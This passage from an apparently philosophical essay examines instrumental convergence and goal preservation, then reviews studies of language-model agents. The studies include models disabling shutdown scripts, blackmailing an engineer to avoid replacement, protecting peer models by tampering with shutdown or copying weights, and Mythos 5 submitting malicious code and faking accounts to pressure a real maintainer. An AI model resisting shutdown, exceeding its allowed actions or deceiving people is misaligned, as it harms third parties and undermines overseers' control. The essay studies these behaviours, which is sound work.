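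Southan also admitted that "timing problem" is a poor name, left over from an earlier version of the argument. The dispute is about whether wanting something now involves caring about what happens after you have stopped wanting it.

### A hundred paperclips against five

An agent could take its future wants into account in several ways, and they lead to different choices. Suppose the machine can make only 5 paperclips in the first hour, whatever it decides, and could make 1,000 staples after the change.

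| What the machine counts | If it refuses | If it accepts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| All paperclips | 100 | 5 | Refuses |
| Paperclips made while it wants paperclips | 100 | 5 | Refuses |
| Chances to make paperclips that it misses while it wants them | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Paperclips made in the next hour | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Whatever it wants at the time | 100 | 1,005 | Accepts |

The standard argument assumes that the machine counts all paperclips. One commenter wrote this as maximising the expected value of

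Σ *V*_*t*₀(*s*_*t*)

Here *s*_*t* is the state of the world at time *t*, and *V*_*t*₀ is the value of that state under the goal the agent has at *t*₀, when it makes the decision. An agent that judges each state by the goal it has at that time uses *V*_*t* instead. As the commenter pointed out, such an agent would want to give itself very easy goals immediately.

Several critics accused the paper of assuming an extremely short-sighted agent, such as one that counts only the next hour's paperclips. Southan denied this, and suggested that an agent might judge the future by its present goal but not count failures that happen once it no longer has that goal. Ronya, in the paper's example, is such an agent. On Monday night she abandons her goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her, and on Tuesday she turns some down. This doesn't count as a failure because she no longer has the goal.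 She would also have had no failures if she had kept the goal, because she would have eaten the cake.

But the paperclip machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, not to avoid failures. Even if it counts only the paperclips it makes while it still has that goal, it gets 100 by refusing and 5 by accepting. The timing problem is therefore most persuasive for goals of not failing at something, and much less persuasive for open-ended goals, which cause the most concern about power.

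Southan accepts that real AI systems may well judge the future by their present goals, and that this could lead them to protect those goals and seek power. The objection is that this prediction assumes something about what such systems are like, whereas the convergence thesis was supposed to apply even to a completely alien mind. That much seems right, because an agent that judges the future by the goals it will have then could be extremely intelligent and still accept staples as its new end.

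If the timing argument worked, it would be hard to confine to goal preservation. Suppose the machine can get more wire only by seizing a city. If it could always drop its goal without making a mistake about means, it could give up paperclips and leave the city alone. Means-rationality would then never strictly require an agent to seek power, because the agent could always stop wanting whatever the power was for. But a machine that counts all paperclips would not be willing to give them up.

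### Randomly chosen desires

Thorstad cites both Gallow and Southan et al. as critics of the idea that instrumental convergence will make machines resist shutdown. But Southan et al. reject goal preservation, the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow's model supports.

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are completely unknown. Each way the world might turn out, or "world" for short, gets a number for how well it would satisfy her desires. An observer treats these numbers as random. The observer expects every world to satisfy Sia equally well, thinks each world is as likely to exceed that expectation by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount, and learns nothing about how much she likes one world from finding out how much she likes another. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected value.

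A means counts as convergent if Sia is more likely to choose it than if she picked at random, so with four options its probability has to be above 1/4. Most of Bostrom's means fail even this weak test. Gallow finds no general bias towards self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources.

The result depends partly on what a world includes. Gallow usually assumes that it includes the choice Sia made, so two different acts never lead to the same world. This lets Sia care about the act as well as its results, like the workshop machine whose utility depended on which commands it sent. For example, she might want to calculate digits of pi but hate to interrupt her calculations to take humanity's atoms.

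With only two options, the model says nothing useful about a single decision. However different their consequences are, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more, she is biased towards acts that *leave less to chance*. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, the spread in the expected value of an act *A* is proportional to

‖*P*_*A*‖ = √(Σ *P*_*A*(*W*)²)

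Here *P*_*A*(*W*) is the probability that *A* leads to world *W*. The result is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and 1/2 for an act equally likely to lead to any of four worlds. The uncertain act has a smaller spread because worlds that Sia loves and hates tend to cancel out. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. If Sia can choose one certain act or either of two such gambles, she takes the certain act with probability of about 0.40 and each gamble with probability of about 0.30.

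This is not a reason to expect the agent to make herself smarter. Gallow points out that the agent can't know what she would choose after improving her mind, so the improvement may leave more to chance.

Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires, at least in simple cases. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make her choose *a*. She could bring about three worlds: keeping her desires and taking *a*, keeping them and taking *b*, and changing them and taking *a*. If the values she assigns to these worlds come from the same distribution, each world is equally likely to be her favourite. Two of them involve keeping her desires, so she keeps them with probability 2/3. If she cares only about the prize, she never has a reason to change her desires, because keeping them lets her take whichever prize she prefers.

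The last bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia sees one prize a day for five days and must take one, which ends the game. Only one of her five possible plans takes the first prize, so she waits on the first day with probability 4/5.

An agent with this bias does not necessarily try to stay alive, because the bias is towards acts that might lead to more choices, even if they might also lead to death and so to none. Gallow illustrates this with a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Many more plans begin with playing than with stopping, so Sia will probably play.

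None of the biases needs to be large. If you ask people for a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone says either. Similarly, Sia might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be unlikely to do either.

The model is a good test of what intelligence alone implies, but a poor guide to agents that resemble a paperclip maximiser. If Sia's desires are random, an observer who learns that she would love to have 100 paperclips can infer nothing about how she would feel about 99. By contrast, anyone who knows that a machine wants as many paperclips as possible can predict with certainty that it will choose 100 over 5. Gallow also notes that training Sia for a task might make her more likely to want to do it, but sets this aside for the sake of argument.

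### Can both results be right?

Gallow thinks that in many decisions Sia will keep her desires more often than not. Southan and colleagues deny that rationality requires her to keep them. These conclusions are compatible because an agent can usually do something without being irrational when it doesn't. For example, most people usually take the shorter way home, but they aren't irrational when they take a longer one.

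Their assumptions do conflict. Gallow has Sia use her present desires to judge the world in which she has changed them. If she now prefers *b*, getting *a* counts against the change, even though she will be happy with *a* by then. On Southan and colleagues' view, she could change her desires and end up with *a* without making any mistake about means. An observer then couldn't infer from the probability of 2/3 how often rationality leads her to keep her desires.

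A critic of the convergence thesis can therefore combine Gallow's results about resources and survival with the timing problem, but has to choose between the two on goal preservation. The example of the father's life insurance favours Gallow, because people reasonably judge the future by what they want now, even a future in which they will want nothing.

Some agents can achieve a goal even after giving it up. Gallow distinguishes *sophisticated* agents, which predict what they will want to do later and plan around it, from *resolute* agents, which choose the best plan and stick to it even when it stops being the best option. A resolute Marian might finish her wall on the second day because that was the plan, even though she no longer cared what colour it was. If she could stick to the plan even after her goal changed, she wouldn't need to press the button. Preserving goals matters most to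 agents that decide each day based on what they want that day.

### Ends that are still taking shape

The paperclip machine has an exact goal, but people often begin with only a rough idea of what they want. A woman might set out to write a good novel without knowing what it will be about. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum bases his theory of instrumental rationality on ends like hers, which take time to achieve and leave partly open what would count as achieving them. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, he gives the simpler example of baking a cake. This activity has gaps, during which the baker does things that aren't means to the cake.

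Andreou (2023) discusses one of Tenenbaum's central ideas, that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. The novelist can take any particular day off without harming her book, but if she takes every day off, she will never write it. This idea weakens the timing argument in a different way from the critic's reply about Marian. Southan and colleagues look for a time at which the agent goes wrong, find none, and conclude that the agent didn't go wrong. If Tenenbaum is right, that conclusion doesn't follow.

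Tenenbaum's theory may also provide a weaker kind of goal preservation. Haase objects that the theory seems to make it instrumentally irrational to abandon all of one's particular ends. If so, an agent might be free to exchange the goal of making paperclips for the goal of making staples, but not to let someone erase all its goals without replacing them. It would have a reason to always have some end or other, which is much less than Bostrom needs.

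Some agents may not have a complete set of preferences to protect. Kim cites evidence that people often construct their preferences when they face a decision, and proposes a minimal form of instrumental rationality that requires consistency only in relation to a particular goal. A person who has never compared paperclips with staples has no preference between them yet. She has to form one, and her decision can't contradict an earlier ranking because she didn't have one.

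The novelist does have something to protect, but it is her ability to choose a plot later rather than a fixed description of her book. Suppose two plots appeal to her, and she thinks each is equally likely to seem better once she has written a few chapters. Someone offers to commit her permanently to one of them today. If a book with the better plot is worth 10 to her and the other is worth nothing, committing now has an expected value of 5. If she waits, she loses 1 in wasted chapters but can choose the better plot, so waiting is worth 9. She should refuse to have her goal fixed, whereas Bostrom would expect an agent that knew exactly what it wanted to accept.

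She would also refuse to be turned into a contented accountant, much as the paperclip machine would refuse to be made to want staples. She treats a new plot differently because she sees it as progress on her own project, while she thinks becoming an accountant would stop that project.

This affects how much she will save for her later self. Suppose saving some money costs her 3 now and will be worth 10 to her later self. If she gives her later self's ends a fraction *e* of the weight of her own, saving is worthwhile when 10*e* is greater than 3. She might set *e* at 0.9 for a later self who is a novelist with a different plot and at 0.1 for one who is an accountant, so she would save only for the novelist.

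An agent that expects its ends to develop in a way it approves of may want money and other general-purpose means even more than an agent with a fixed goal does, because it doesn't yet know what it will need. If Ngo is right that agents build their values while they gather resources, leaving their ends open would not make them less interested in power.

However, it could make them easier to correct. The novelist can welcome an editor who persuades her that her plot is dull, because good criticism helps her find out what she wants to write. She would turn away a hypnotist who offered to produce the same change of mind. The paperclip machine has no reason to distinguish between the editor and the hypnotist, since it would make 5 paperclips after listening to either.

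## Language-model agents: what their behaviour shows about means and ends

An engineer who built a paperclip machine would know its goal because she would have written it, but nobody writes the goals of a language model. Its developers train it to predict large amounts of text, then to answer questions and follow instructions, and they find out afterwards what it tends to choose. If they also let it use tools, such as a command line or an email account, it can work as an agent for hours at a time.

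Philosophers disagree about whether a language-model agent literally wants anything, but the convergence argument requires only that it choose as if it were picking means to suit its ends. Researchers can look for that pattern in its behaviour.

### How to tell a means from an end

Suppose a man carries an umbrella to work. He might carry it for the rain, because it was his father's and he loves it, or because everyone at his bank carries one. Nobody can tell which by watching him on a rainy workday. But if he carries it for the rain, he will leave it at home when the forecast is dry. If he loves it, he will take it anyway. If he carries it to fit in at the bank, he will take it on dry workdays and leave it at home on rainy weekends.

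Researchers can test an AI agent in the same way. They can stop something from being useful to the agent and see whether the agent still pursues it. They can also keep it useful and change the setting, for example by rewording the instructions or giving the agent a different name.

| How the agent values staying switched on | If staying on stops being useful | If it stays useful but the setting changes |
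|---|---|---|
| As a means | It stops resisting shutdown | It still resists |
| For its own sake | It still resists | It still resists |
| Only in certain settings | It may still resist | It may stop resisting |

The test can mislead. A man who loves his mink coat only while it is useful will lose interest in it when the weather turns warm, and so will a man who only wanted to keep warm, though only the second would have swapped it for Korsgaard's parka. An agent can also keep doing something out of habit, like the maze agent that collected keys it had no use for. And telling an agent that something is useless won't change its behaviour if it doesn't believe the message.

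### Asking models what they prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the option listed first.

They then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. Because a model doesn't always answer the same question in the same way, they treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

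*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ_*x* − μ_*y*) / √(σ_*x*² + σ_*y*²))

Here Φ converts the gap between the two means into a probability, which is one half when the means are equal. The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest models, preferences were circular, like the airline passenger's preferences among seats, in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some states for what they lead to. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states, two final states and probabilities linking them. For example, the starting states might be practising the piano and not practising, and the final states passing and failing an exam. The chance of passing is 70 per cent with practice and 20 per cent without. If a model rates passing at 10 and failing at 0, and values practice only for the exam, it should rate practising at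 7 and not practising at 2. A rating of 9 for practising would mean that the model also valued it for something other than the exam.

More capable models gave ratings that fitted this pattern more closely. When the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, the fit stayed poor, so the good fit was not automatic. This is decent evidence that the models treat some things as means in their answers. It is not evidence for exclusive labels, since a model could place a little value on practice itself and still come close to the pattern. It also doesn't show that passing the exam is an end, because a model might rate passing highly only for the sake of a career in music.

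The test also doesn't check whether a model rates practice lower after being convinced that practice has stopped working, which would be the most informative step.

Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. Models of all sizes had a moderate preference for non-coercive power. Larger models mostly disliked gaining power by force, though a few capable ones did not. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, would care only about whether force worked. The dislike of force might mean that a model cares how it gets power, which would conflict with outcome-only evaluation, but a model that cared only about results could also dislike force because it harms people.

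Mazeika and colleagues also studied fixed ends, by presenting models with futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models rated reversals of their strong preferences less favourably. An agent that judges the future by its present ends would give such answers. The researchers add that their results don't show models actively resisting changes to their values.

GPT-4o's choices about money suggest that an agent's preferences could shift even if nobody altered its goals. Offered $1,000 now or a different sum up to five years later, it discounted the future hyperbolically, as people tend to. If a sum that is *n* months away is worth the sum divided by 1 + *n*, then $1,500 in thirteen months beats $1,000 in twelve, by about 107 to 77. A year later, the $1,000 is available at once and wins by 1,000 to 750. An agent that foresaw this reversal would have a reason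 to restrict its later choices. Nobody has observed such a reversal, because a model that answers each question afresh doesn't go through the year between the two choices.

All of this evidence consists of choices models made when asked. In a separate check, the researchers asked the models open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their own top-rated option a little over 60 per cent of the time. Their ratings therefore predict their choices, but far from perfectly, and stating a choice is still very different from acting on it. The models tested also date from early 2025 and are much less capable than today's.

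### Resisting shutdown to finish a quiz

In 2025, the research group Palisade gave models a chance to resist being shut down while they worked through a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems, for instance by disabling the script.

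*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, by Schlatter and colleagues, reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several leading models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown. But the models differed greatly, and Thorstad argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen may well be evidence against widespread resistance.

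The wording and position of the instructions also made a difference. Models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it appeared in the user's message. An instruction's position doesn't change how useful it is for the model to stay on. If anything, an agent that cared about obedience should take standing instructions more seriously. This looks like an effect of the setting and is hard to explain by any sensible set of ends.

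Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* offers a more ordinary explanation, based on the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out as it worked. The paper concludes that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main job. The model often suspected that the shutdown warning was part of the puzzle. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room, where a visitor who is told that taking the key will end the game might reasonably assume that the announcement is part of the game.

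When the researchers stated clearly that allowing shutdown took priority over the problems, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini, the last two from OpenAI, stopped resisting. Palisade had also tried stronger wordings, which reduced resistance without always ending it. In another version, the instructions asked the models to shut down only once they had finished, and they all complied.

By the umbrella test, staying on looks like a means, because the models stopped trying to stay on once the problems were done and it was no longer useful. But DeepMind's researchers don't claim to have ruled out a wish to survive, and a small calculation shows why they couldn't. Suppose a model gives a weight of 3 to finishing the problems, 1 to staying on for its own sake, 2 to a vague request to allow shutdown, and 5 to a clear one.

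- With problems left and a vague request, the model resists, by 4 to 2.
- With problems left and a clear request, it complies, by 5 to 4.
- With no problems left and a vague request, it complies, by 2 to 1.

This model gives final value to staying on, yet it would have complied in both of DeepMind's new versions. To detect the weight of 1, an experimenter would have to remove both the request and the problems, and let the model choose whether to end a session that nobody needed.

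Critics replied that DeepMind had not explained away instrumental convergence. On their view, a model that disables a script to finish a quiz is reasoning as the argument predicts, and a model that complies with a clear instruction gives that instruction more weight than the quiz. DeepMind's defenders answered that a goal from the prompt is much less worrying than one the model has in every conversation. If models take their goals from prompts, developers can put restrictions in the prompt too.

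Both points seem right, and together they show that the argument barely depends on lasting ends. A model that solves maths problems in the morning and books flights in the afternoon doesn't have fixed ends over the day. But if staying on is useful for both jobs, it has a reason to resist shutdown during each, and it can work out that reason from scratch each time. The thesis therefore applies just as well to one model with a different goal in every session as to many different agents. However, a model that forgets each goal at the end of the session would have no reason to store up resources for the next session.

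### Accepting a replacement

The parka test is whether an agent will give way to something that does the job equally well. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran an experiment close to this test, putting models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. The models learned from the emails that an engineer was about to replace them and that he was having an affair, and some threatened to expose him. Most models still resorted to blackmail in a version where they had no goal of their own to protect and the emails stated that the replacement had exactly the same priorities.

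If a model wanted to survive only so that somebody would look after the company, it should have accepted the replacement. But some models wrote that they couldn't verify the claim about the replacement's priorities. An agent that distrusts its successor can resist replacement while valuing its own survival only as a means. Other models simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes.

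In a later study, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a scenario in which it could sabotage research, and varied the name of the AI in the story. The model misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude, and much more often when the AI had another, randomly chosen name. The name made no difference to how useful sabotage would be. Kutasov and colleagues think the model took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction would. If they are right, part of what looked like a desire to survive was more like acting, though it could still do harm.

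Some models also protect other models. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, describes them inflating another model's scores, tampering with shutdown mechanisms and copying a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) elsewhere, often without explicit incentive. Bostrom's argument doesn't easily explain this, because another model's survival often doesn't help a model complete its own task.

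According to Fortune (2026), University of California researchers who studied this behaviour suggested that it might come from a general aversion to harming other agents, or from something like solidarity among AIs. It could reflect relational final value, if a model cares about another because it is a fellow AI. It could also be imitation, since models learn from text that contains many examples of people protecting their friends. An experimenter could try to distinguish a general aversion to harm from solidarity among AIs by replacing the other model with a person, a dog or a spreadsheet. The aversion should extend to the dog but solidarity should not, and neither should extend to the spreadsheet.

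### Harm that a model recognises and causes anyway

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could attack computer systems. It had given them internet access and turned off the safeguards that normally block such work. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise by submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

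Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as invented characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether that belief explained the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of the work so far with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to sixteen pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was live. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet's responses, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

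After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but its behaviour didn't change. With all sixteen additions, it attacked in every trial. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 trials out of 25. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 3 to 30 per cent, but the instruction clearly made much more difference than the facts about the victim.

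The researchers varied the harm and kept the attack equally useful, so the experiment tests whether Mythos 5's concern for real people limits the means it will use, not whether it valued the attack as a means. The concern appeared in the model's answers but had no visible effect on its work, which suggests a value that depends on the setting. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they had no access to the details.

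A concern that is weak in every setting would produce the same pattern. An agent that values finishing the exercise at 10 and sparing a stranger at 2 will truthfully say that the attack is harmful and attack anyway. The two explanations predict different behaviour when a harmless route works equally well. An agent with a weak concern would take the harmless route, while one whose concern switches off during work would be indifferent. A third possibility is that the agent knows what people call harmful but has never cared about avoiding it.

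The model's reasoning makes this harder to sort out. Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file meant for AI coding assistants, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. They call this motivated reasoning, and it resembles that of a man who wants another drink and convinces himself that he won't be driving until later. Motivated reasoning undermines the umbrella test, which relies on changing an agent's beliefs without changing its ends. The experimenter can't do that if the agent adjusts its beliefs to suit its ends.

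Other models also showed the gap between answers and actions seen in Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in conditions where they had said an attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 per cent of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about real harm.

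The exception was the newer Claude Opus 5.5, which did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often recognised that its alignment might be being tested. An agent that behaves well because it suspects a test may value good behaviour only as a means, and the study can't show what it would do unobserved. Anthropic had the opposite difficulty in its own simulation of a similar incident. Two other new models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

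These results bear mainly on outcome-only evaluation, in which an agent judges a step only by whether it helps with the task. Such an agent will treat a stranger's project like any other tool, and Mythos 5 behaved very much like that with its sixteen additions. But it usually obeyed when its summary included an instruction not to attack, so restrictions on its means could still affect it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task as one of two alignment problems behind the incidents. The loyal friend would have the same fault if its inner loop stopped consulting the outer one while it planned the party.

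### Can training give a model values that carry over?

Kutasov and colleagues compared ways of training such values. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each version misbehaved in the blackmail scenario and others involving research sabotage and framing people for crimes.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
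| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

The advice needed only about a twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of examples. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude redrafted each one to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training.

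The last row is the most informative for the umbrella test. In the advice examples, a person faces the dilemma and the model only talks, while in the test the model faces it alone and can act. A value might carry over from the advice to the test, but a habit of refusing blackmail would not obviously do so. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader set of automated audits. Training directly on near-copies of the test lowered misbehaviour on the test without improving the audit results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such near-copies, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. A model can therefore score low for misbehaviour on a test that resembles its training even if the value it learned depends on the setting.

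The explanations changed too. Models that chose blackmail often argued that their goal was to serve American interests and that they couldn't do so after being decommissioned, which is Bostrom's argument for self-preservation almost word for word. After the advice training, the model considered the same argument and rejected it, writing that "the integrity with which I pursue goals matters". If that explanation is sincere, training can move a model away from judging acts only by their outcomes and towards something like Grietzer's rule, which requires an act to be good in itself as well as useful. But the model wrote this explanation for its user, and a model can learn to write well about integrity without integrity influencing its choices.

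In another experiment, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and the improvement lasted through later training by trial and error. Yet the trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and when asked what they themselves believed. Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) reports that teaching a model the document that describes its intended behaviour helps later alignment training generalise.

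Lindsey (2026), from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues show that some methods can carry over, while Lindsey describes what usually happens. Kutasov and colleagues ran controlled comparisons, but on older models and mostly in short fictional scenarios. They say they have also used these methods on every Claude model Anthropic has released since Opus 4.5. That presumably includes Mythos 5, which gave good answers but still attacked.

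If a model's values tend to fail in long and difficult tasks, they fail where the convergence argument is strongest. The model could then give conscientious advice in conversation but behave much more like a paperclip maximiser during those tasks. An observer who judged it by its conversations would underestimate how much power it might seek.

Researchers could look for the difference inside a model. Lindsey wants more of this work because models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so studies like DeepMind's, which relied on reading Gemini's notes, may become harder to repeat. Mazeika and colleagues have shown that a simple statistical tool can predict a model's preferences from its internal activity, and that it works better on larger models. In principle, such a tool could show whether the value a model places on staying on drops when its task ends.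 But they trained theirs on models' answers to questions, so in a model like Mythos 5 it might correctly detect a concern for strangers that has no effect on what the model does.
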